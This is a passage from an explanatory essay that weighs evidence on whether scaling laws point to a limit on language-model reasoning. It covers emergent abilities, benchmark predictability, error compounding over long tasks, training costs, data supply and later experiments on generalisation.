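| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute when it appeared (FLOP) |
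|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

(LaMDA and PaLM were Google models.)

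The last row shows why a flat score isn't proof of a limit. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on the Word in Context test when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suggested that GPT-3's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3, later beat chance on the test with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

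Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks. The loss fell as models got larger, even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. So the models were improving before their scores rose, but the falling loss didn't indicate when that rise would start.

### The argument that emergence is a mirage

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the sudden jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently. If the test credits only fully correct answers, the score is the accuracy per digit raised to the fifth power.

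| Accuracy per digit | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

A steady improvement from 50% to 80% accuracy per digit can look like a sudden jump in arithmetic ability if only fully correct answers count. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, the jump disappeared and larger models got steadily more of the digits right.

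This explains some cases well, but probably not all. Wei and colleagues had already considered it and pointed out that jumps also occur on tests that require a single choice, where no answer can be partly correct. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), disputes that the jumps "evaporate" under other measures and reports that they persist on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from phonetic script.

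A smooth measure can also give credit for the wrong thing. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make this objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. On a test with four options per question, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is twice as good (lower is better), even though its probabilities don't depend on the question either.

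Du and colleagues conclude that abilities appear once the pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains even when ability is measured on a continuous scale. If they are right, loss is a useful guide to ability, but researchers find each threshold only when a model crosses it. Human-level reasoning may have a threshold too, and neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's formula shows where it would be.

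A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong option 0.15, so it answers correctly. After more training, it gives the right option 0.30 and that wrong option 0.35. Its loss on the right answer has fallen by 0.41 nats, but it now answers incorrectly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies these changes in the probability of wrong options as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict.

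### Predicting GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI showed that some scores are predictable anyway. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. It recorded the HumanEval predictions before GPT-4's training ended.

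The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. They published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method extrapolates from the success rates of smaller models, so it works only on problems that those models solve at least occasionally. It can predict that a larger model will solve these problems more reliably, but it can't predict whether the larger model will solve problems that no smaller model has solved, which is where a limit on reasoning would show up.

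Some trends also reversed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models scored lower than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did very well. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a low score for GPT-4.

### How often scores follow loss

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how closely scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and others followed a simple curve based on loss. Only 18 of the 46 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or had no trend.

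The result shows that a good fit between loss and score on one task is a poor reason to expect a good fit on another. It doesn't mean that scaling failed on 61% of the tasks, because a sudden jump in score counts as irregular even though it is an improvement.

The relationship also changed with the text used to measure the loss. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4. The C4 models seemed better when they measured it on computer code, even though the models and their scores were the same.

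Small differences in experimental design also mattered. Lourie and colleagues could compare results for ten of the tasks with another research group's, and three showed a different trend. In one case, there seemed to be no trend because the models' losses were too close together. The analysis uses data from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make scores easier to predict. They also note that models with the same pretraining loss tend to get similar scores even when they differ in size. Loss is therefore informative about reasoning, but not reliable enough to be used as a measure of it.

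Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) got more encouraging results by ignoring loss and predicting scores directly from compute. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that minus the logarithm of accuracy, adjusted for lucky guesses, falls as a power law in compute. If multiplying compute by some factor raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 71%, multiplying by the same factor again raises it to 84%, and a third time to 92%.

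They fitted the curve to smaller runs and used it to predict scores on 12 benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems.

These results probably look better partly because the Apple team kept the training method and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. The team also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the curves start after an ability has appeared and can't be used to predict when one will. The extrapolation was also short, at 6.7 times compared with a thousand times for GPT-4.

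The Apple formula has no constant that would keep accuracy below 100% because Krajewski and colleagues assumed that a model with unlimited compute would get everything right, apart from questions with faulty answer keys. The formula therefore isn't evidence that models have no ceiling.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) comes closer to the question about limits. It estimates how well a model can score, given its pretraining compute, once developers have applied all their later training. The estimate is a curve that 98% of models at each level of compute fall on or below. The researchers use the 98th percentile instead of the highest score because public results contain many outliers. Their data cover about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and 2,400 more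 that they tested themselves.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.7 times Chinchilla's compute, the curves give these scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | A mixture of difficult reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of academic subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% |
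| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

To find out whether the curves last, Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. In maths, more new models beat the curve than expected. The old curves also held on most tasks for the models they tested themselves, which were released up to March 2026, with the main exceptions again in maths.

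Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable maths score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end, so the early scores were not a ceiling for models of that size. (The 54% for maths in the table is lower because it comes from a single curve that doesn't account for release dates.) On MMLU-Pro, the attainable score rose from 15% to 52%. Part of the rise may reflect extra pretraining, since a model of fixed size can train on more text.

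Models with only pretraining were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it in maths and instruction-following. Much of models' maths ability therefore comes from later training, the effect of which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

The stable curves also provide some support for sceptics. On BBH and MuSR, which both test reasoning, two years of new training methods did little to raise the best scores at a given level of compute. But scores still rose with compute, so this is evidence that progress on these tests depends on scale, not that it has stopped. The fitted curves flatten at high compute, but Zhang and colleagues chose a shape that has to flatten eventually. They also warn that a new type of model or training could raise the whole curve.

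### Unpredictability works against both sides

In *AI scaling myths* (2024), from their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people misread the scaling laws. The laws predict only how well a model guesses the next word. This hardly matters to users, who care about new abilities, and no law predicts that these will keep appearing as models grow. An ability would be predictable if we had a measure of it that improved smoothly with scale, but such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

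Later evidence mostly supports this. Lourie and colleagues found irregular scores on most tasks, and the successful predictions by OpenAI and Apple covered abilities that smaller models already had.

But the argument weakens forecasts of a ceiling as much as forecasts of success. If loss doesn't reliably predict new abilities, they could still appear when it falls slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is "anyone's guess" which abilities will emerge with ten times the scale. Yet they are far more confident about AGI, seeing "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to it.

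Their confidence has to come from other arguments. The main one is that language models may learn only the tasks represented in their training data. If so, progress would stop once the data stopped covering new tasks. As evidence, they cite models' poor results in 2024 on benchmarks that test how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. They call this evidence incomplete and accept that people can reasonably interpret it differently. Their other arguments are about the supply of text and the cost of large models. Either constraint could stop scaling without showing a limit on reasoning.

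### From step accuracy to task length

A small improvement can also matter more than a benchmark score suggests, because reasoning usually takes many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start with a simple model of a long task. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting through *t* steps is then *p* to the power of *t*. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

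H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a benchmark of single steps rises by less than one percentage point, but it can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

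The fall in loss would be even harder to see. If the probability a model gives the right token at each step rose from 0.99 to 0.999, its loss on that token would fall from 0.010 to 0.001 nats. If only one token in every 1,000 improved this way and the rest stayed the same, the average loss would fall by about 0.00001 nats.

Longer tasks still require much more compute. Under the formula, the model has to halve its error rate to double the length of the task. In DeepMind's results, ten times the compute cuts excess loss by only about 30%. If errors on the important steps fell at the same rate, ten times the compute would allow tasks about 43% longer. Errors on those steps may fall faster or slower than the average, and we can't tell which from the scaling laws.

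### What happens when models carry out long tasks

To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave seven open models a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

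All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although they shouldn't have had an advantage in knowledge. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking, but they had at most four sizes from each family, which is too few to fit a scaling law.

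The simple formula did not hold for these models, because their accuracy fell as the task went on. The researchers found one of the causes by replacing the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Making the model bigger did not fix this. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still became less accurate when it contained mistakes.

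Versions of Qwen3 that learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers also gave models many words at once and recorded the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models managed more than six words. With it, the leading models of 2025 did far better:

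| Model | Longest list | Accuracy per step implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it assumes that steps are independent, but it shows how a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step could produce an 18-fold difference in length.

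Models in these experiments failed even when they had the plan and all the facts, which counts against treating failure on a long task as proof that a system can't reason. The experiments don't show that models can make good plans of their own. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where there are many possible actions and sometimes several correct plans. Measured time horizons, the lengths of realistic tasks that systems can complete, are more direct evidence of how well models do such work.

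### LeCun's argument from the same formula

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same mathematics in 2023 to reach the opposite conclusion. In slides for a debate at New York University, he called language models that generate one token after another "doomed". If each token has a probability *e* of taking the output outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 500 tokens would be correct less than 1% of the time.

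In his posts on the argument, collected on a Japanese page titled *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), LeCun accepts that training can make *e* smaller but says that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He concludes that researchers need models that don't generate text one token at a time. PPC Land reports that he has proposed his own design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, as the better approach.

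If *e* can never fall below some fixed value, the length of a reliable answer has a limit, but that limit could be very high. With a permanent error rate of one in 10,000 tokens, a system would have an even chance of producing 6,931 tokens without a mistake. People also make mistakes in long calculations.

The argument also assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes that in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself because its training data pull it back towards the truth.

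A system that can correct its mistakes can complete many more steps. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes. Then only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, so the system has an even chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69. Miranda (2026) makes the same distinction in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The algebra is correct, but experiments have to show whether it describes a real system, especially one with a program that checks its work.

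Sinha and colleagues' results support LeCun only for models that answer immediately. In those models, one mistake makes the next more likely, so his formula is too optimistic. In models that reason in writing first, earlier mistakes had no measurable effect on later turns. Both kinds of model generate text one token at a time, so this is evidence against the idea that errors must build up in any system that works this way.

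## Price the diminishing returns

A system that makes fewer mistakes can reason for longer, but each further cut in its error rate takes more compute than the one before. The cost claim is that these cuts become unaffordable before a model reasons as well as a person. Testing this claim requires converting the scaling curves into amounts of text, electricity and money.

### Ord's scaling paradox

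In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay first published in January 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling has worked impressively well even though the laws behind it describe very poor returns. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each step brought an obvious improvement, but Ord points out that we would expect one from 70 times the resources in any other field.

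Ord measures progress by the reciprocal of the loss, which he calls accuracy (it isn't the share of correct answers). Under OpenAI's law, compute has to grow as the 20th power of this accuracy. Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable if the computation it needs grows exponentially with its size. When the computation grows as a power of the size instead, that power is rarely higher than 3 in practical problems.

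The 20th power applies to the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. Compute grows as roughly the 6.5th power of the reciprocal of the excess loss under DeepMind's published formula, and the 5.6th power under Epoch AI's refit. Both rates are very steep, so Ord's main point still holds.

Ord doesn't conclude that scaling must stop. AI companies started with small budgets, so they could afford to multiply their spending thousands of times, and a system that replaced much of human labour would repay enormous costs. Revenue could also grow faster than ability. The paradox is therefore a reason to expect costs to rise, but using it to argue for a limit also requires an estimate of how much compute human-level reasoning needs.

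### Coveney and Succi's wall

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, go further and call it intractable to make language models reliable enough for science. They treat the loss as if it were the error in a computer simulation. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples (an exponent of 0.5), so an error ten times smaller takes 100 times the work. Scientists already find that demanding. The same improvement takes 10 billion times the resources with an exponent of 0.1, which Coveney and Succi consider generous to language models, and 10²⁰ times with OpenAI's compute exponent of 0.05.

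The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold cut in the total loss is the wrong target. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.94 nats, and a tenth of that is far below either estimate of the floor. Under DeepMind's formula, no amount of compute would reach it, and even a perfect predictor would miss it. Only the excess loss, the part above the floor, measures how far a model is from the best possible predictions.

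| What falls to a tenth | Resources needed |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo error | 100 times |
| Total loss, exponent 0.1 | 10 billion times |
| Total loss, exponent 0.05 | 10²⁰ times |
| Excess loss, DeepMind's published formula | about 3 million times |
| Excess loss, refitted formula | about 400,000 times |

Another correction helps Coveney and Succi's case. Suppose a model gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads. That is off by 10 points and gives an excess loss of 0.0204 nats. Changing the probability to 51% cuts the error tenfold but the excess loss about a hundredfold, to 0.0002 nats. To make a model's probabilities ten times more accurate, developers would therefore have to cut the excess loss about a hundredfold. By the published formula, that takes around 10¹³ times the compute, even more than 10 billion times.

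But reliable answers don't always need accurate probabilities. If two models each choose their most likely answer, and one gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.9, both will be right. How often a model is right depends on which errors remain, and Coveney and Succi don't measure this. They take their exponents from OpenAI's 2020 paper and report no error rates on scientific problems.

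They concede much of this. They call the loss a "pseudo-metric", accept that a slightly wrong next word often does no harm, and leave reasoning models out of the analysis. They think the problem would disappear if models had to do quantitative work, where errors are unambiguous. Even then, someone would have to measure how fast those errors fall, because the exponent for ordinary text may not apply.

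Coveney and Succi also suggest why the exponents are small. Neural networks turn well-behaved inputs into outputs with "fat tails", in which extreme values are fairly common, and estimating such a distribution accurately takes far more data. Large datasets also contain many accidental correlations. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it. They also don't claim that progress has stopped. They define a true wall as a point where more resources make results worse, and they say that language models haven't reached one.

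### What ten or a hundred times the compute would buy

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that compute went to pretraining and was split optimally between parameters and text, DeepMind's published formula would give an excess loss of 0.085 nats, and the refitted formula would give 0.047. The table shows what larger runs would add, assuming 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

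| Run | Fall in loss, published formula (nats) | Fall in loss, refitted formula (nats) | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | | | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Ten times larger | 0.025 | 0.016 | 6.5 trillion | 129 trillion |
| A hundred times larger | 0.043 | 0.026 | 20 trillion | 408 trillion |

So a hundred times the compute would lower the total loss by only 1% to 2%. OpenAI's law predicts a 21% drop, but it assumes no minimum loss and is less believable at this scale. All three figures are long extrapolations, because the starting point already uses about 850 times Chinchilla's compute.

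Even a fall of 0.025 nats is over ten times the gap between the two imaginary models that differed on one decisive word in 1,000. It could accompany a large improvement in reasoning or none.

A training run ten times the size of Grok 4's looks affordable. Meta used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, running 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip averaged about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. One of the largest AI data centers, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At the same rate per chip, it could finish the tenfold run in about seven months. The site has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion.

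A run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would occupy ten such sites for the same seven months. Together they would have 11 gigawatts of power capacity and $350 billion of buildings and equipment, which the owners could use for other work afterwards. If the equipment lasts five years, seven months of it costs about $4 billion for the smaller run and $40 billion for the larger one, before electricity and staff. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending was growing fourfold a year. The larger run would cost about as much as a year of Anthropic's compute spending at that quarter's level.

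### How large a run is possible by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, with training spread across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 times |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 times |
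| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 times |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through the network's layers and between chips. Training must process one batch of text after another, so these delays limit how much training a developer can fit into a few months, however many chips it buys.

Epoch AI considered the constraints together and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably run short first. Such a run would need about 6 gigawatts, assuming chips become four times as efficient, developers switch to less precise arithmetic, and training runs last three times as long as Llama's. It would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's and would remove about 60% of the remaining excess loss according to DeepMind's published formula, or about 66% according to the refitted one.

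The direct approach estimates the compute needed to write an undetectable scientific paper, which gives a target to compare this with. If the judge needs 50 times as much text as a perfect one, the refitted formula puts the target at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size of run that Epoch AI considers feasible. The published formula puts it at 3 × 10³¹, 150 times more. Even if we accept the method, whether the target is within reach this decade depends on which of two fits to nearly the same small training runs we use.

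Companies also may not build fast enough, even if a 400-fold increase in training compute is technically feasible. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the increase would take less than four years. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training compute grew at 2.5-fold a year, the increase would take six and a half years.

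Developers can increase training compute faster than chip sales grow for a while by concentrating chips in one place. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. Developers can also train for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that trains for too long will finish with outdated methods. Epoch AI thinks this limit could slow the growth of training compute after 2027.

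### The supply of text

Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens once duplicates are removed, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion if private data are included. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion. Kim and colleagues put the stock's growth at 3% a year, compared with a fourfold annual increase in pretraining compute.

Much of the web is also poor training material. The filtering for FineWeb, a public dataset, removed about 85% of the tokens. The same filtering would leave 75 trillion of the 500 trillion tokens, so a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would have to go through them 1.7 times, and one a hundred times the size 5.4 times. Whether text limits scaling therefore depends on how much a model learns from repeated tokens.

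Early results were encouraging. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. The paper's formula for the value of repeated text is

effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5. However often the model repeats its text, the total can never exceed 16U.

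A 0.5% penalty from repeating data adds about 0.01 nats to the loss. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would lower the loss by only 0.016 to 0.025 nats, so repetition that hardly matters for a small model could cancel much of the gain for a very large one.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the penalty by comparing models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on the same amount of fresh text. The second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about five passes. The extra loss, in bits per byte, followed

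extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07

where z is the number of extra passes times the number of parameters, divided by the number of unique tokens.

The two formulas give very different penalties for the largest run, which makes 5.4 passes through 75 trillion tokens. The 2023 formula implies about 0.001 nats per token. Chai and Xiong's formula, assuming four bytes per token, implies about 0.07, more than the whole gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. For a tenfold increase, it implies only about 0.003 nats.

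Neither formula is reliable at this scale. Chai and Xiong fitted theirs to models with at most 361 million parameters, and it predicts about three times the penalty that the 2023 team measured in its 8.7-billion-parameter model. The 2023 formula can't represent a model that gets worse with repetition, as happened in about a quarter of Chai and Xiong's comparable runs. A tenfold increase therefore looks possible with filtered web text, but a hundredfold increase may need something more.

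Better training methods can get more out of a fixed amount of text. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, the models eventually got worse as they grew or repeated the text, but stronger weight decay fixed this. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further, and the team estimates that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination. A single model trained to imitate eight averaged ones kept 83% of the benefit. The team's projections suggest these savings would persist with more text, though 200 million tokens is far fewer than 75 trillion.

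Another option is to have a language model rewrite existing documents, for instance as tutorials or question-and-answer lists. Coveney and Succi warn that training on machine-written text could cause errors to accumulate, but the evidence for careful rewriting is more encouraging. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, starting from only 5 billion tokens of web text. At every size, adding rewrites by a model of the same size, trained on the same text, gave a lower loss than the best run on the original text alone.

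They also trained a 22-billion-parameter model on web text, 32% of which a smaller model had rewritten. The larger model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the smaller one, with about a tenth of its training compute, although it did slightly worse on average. A rewriter's ability therefore doesn't strictly limit what another model can learn from its rewrites. The experiments don't show how far developers can extend the supply of training text this way, since every rewrite starts from an existing document.

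Epoch AI's central guess is that images and video could add the equivalent of roughly 400 trillion tokens to the supply of training data. But Epoch AI found too little research to say how much this would improve a model's use of language.

### Better algorithms

Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute. Ord uses an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the factor at about six, with very wide uncertainty. If compute stayed the same, a threefold yearly reduction would match the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute after a little over four years, and a sixfold reduction after about two and a half.

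Ord replies that this changes the constant in the scaling law but not the exponent. Under DeepMind's published formula, halving the excess loss takes about 90 times as much compute both before and after the improvement, though the starting and final amounts are smaller after it. In computer science, a lower constant doesn't make an algorithm tractable if its resource use grows too fast, because someone can always pose a larger problem.

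Human-level reasoning is a fixed target, however, so the savings bring it closer every year. If the savings are threefold each year, a result that takes $40 billion of compute today would take about $500 million in four years. The excess loss at a fixed budget would fall by about 16% a year, or 24% with sixfold savings. Under the scaling law alone, it would not fall unless spending grew.

The reply is stronger as a warning about how long this can last. Efficiency gains come from research, which needs compute. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. If budgets stop growing, efficiency gains may slow too. Better algorithms also can't reduce a model's loss below the entropy of text.

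The exponent may also change. Hoffmann and colleagues hoped that new methods would raise the one they measured, and researchers at Meta found very different rates of improvement when they fitted curves to different web datasets. Nobody has yet shown a reliably steeper curve at the largest scales, so it would be unwise to count on one.

### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In November 2024, when the press reported Orion's disappointing results, scaling seemed to have reached its limit. That month Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, charging $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output. Lockwood calculates in *GPT 4.5* that these prices were 15 and 10 times those of GPT-4o. Coveney and Succi cite the model as a case of diminishing returns, with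 better writing but little progress in mathematics and science.

Gwern argues in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that the phrase should mean doing worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, comparing the improvement from Orion (GPT-4.5) with the improvement from GPT-4 is misleading, because GPT-4 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-3, while GPT-4.5 used only about 10 times that of GPT-4. If compute is split optimally between parameters and training text each time, both versions of DeepMind's formula predict that loss would fall only about a third as much from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 as from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

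The blogger tmychow tested this in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, using Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models came out within eight months of each other, so most of the differences between them should come from scale. Extrapolating from their compute and benchmark scores suggests that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as expected from ten times the compute. This is moderate evidence that returns to scale hadn't collapsed, though GPT-4.5 also benefited from about two years of better methods, which could have hidden some weakening.

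The price of those returns was a more serious problem, because companies had found cheaper ways to improve their models. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Even while the scaling law holds, a company can sensibly stop enlarging its pretraining runs if spending the same money elsewhere would improve its models more.

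Grok 4 supports this reading. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. The result is evidence against spending on size alone, but we can't tell from it whether the cause was a weak return to scale or a weaker training method.

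Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with its next flagship model, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale post-training. That model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026, but Epoch AI's list from that month still ranked Grok 4's training run as the largest known. No public figure yet shows whether the forecast was right.

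## Weigh the later experiments cited for a limit

Neither the loss curves nor their costs show a point beyond which reasoning can't improve, so some people who believe in a limit also cite three later papers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The papers describe real weaknesses, but none measured how those weaknesses change as language models get larger.

### Functions outside the training data

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) studies in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay the same. For example, if the input contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 8), followed by 5, the model should answer 10.

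The DeepMind team trained Transformers on about a billion sequences of this kind, which contained numbers and no text. Each sequence came from a function in one or two families, such as straight lines and sine waves. The main model had 9.5 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-2 small.

The models did very well on functions from the families they were trained on. A model trained on two families could identify from the examples which family a function came from, and then predicted about as well as a model trained on that family alone.

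The models failed on functions unlike those in training. When the team added a straight line to a sine wave, predictions were reasonable if one of the two dominated but erratic if both contributed substantially. The team also tested sine waves of unusual frequency. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The models handled fairly rare frequencies but failed on the extreme ones.

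Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how much the training data covers than on an ability to generalise. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that language models may learn only the tasks represented in their training data. But a model trained on two families of functions is a poor proxy for one trained on much of the web. Yadlowsky and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what would count as a family of tasks, or a combination of two families, in ordinary language. They also tried turning the numbers into tokens, as a language model would receive them, but couldn't reduce the loss much.

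Even an ideal learner might have failed this test, because if every training sequence comes from a pure line or a pure sine wave, a perfect predictor of that data would treat a mixture as impossible. The experiment therefore shows that a model can predict narrow data very well without generalising beyond it, but it doesn't show what a model learns from much broader data.

The team compared three model sizes, from 0.2 million to 9.5 million parameters, but only on choosing between familiar function families, where larger models generally did better. The team didn't test how model size affected performance on unfamiliar functions, so the paper has no trend that could suggest a limit.

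### Reviewing an answer without outside help

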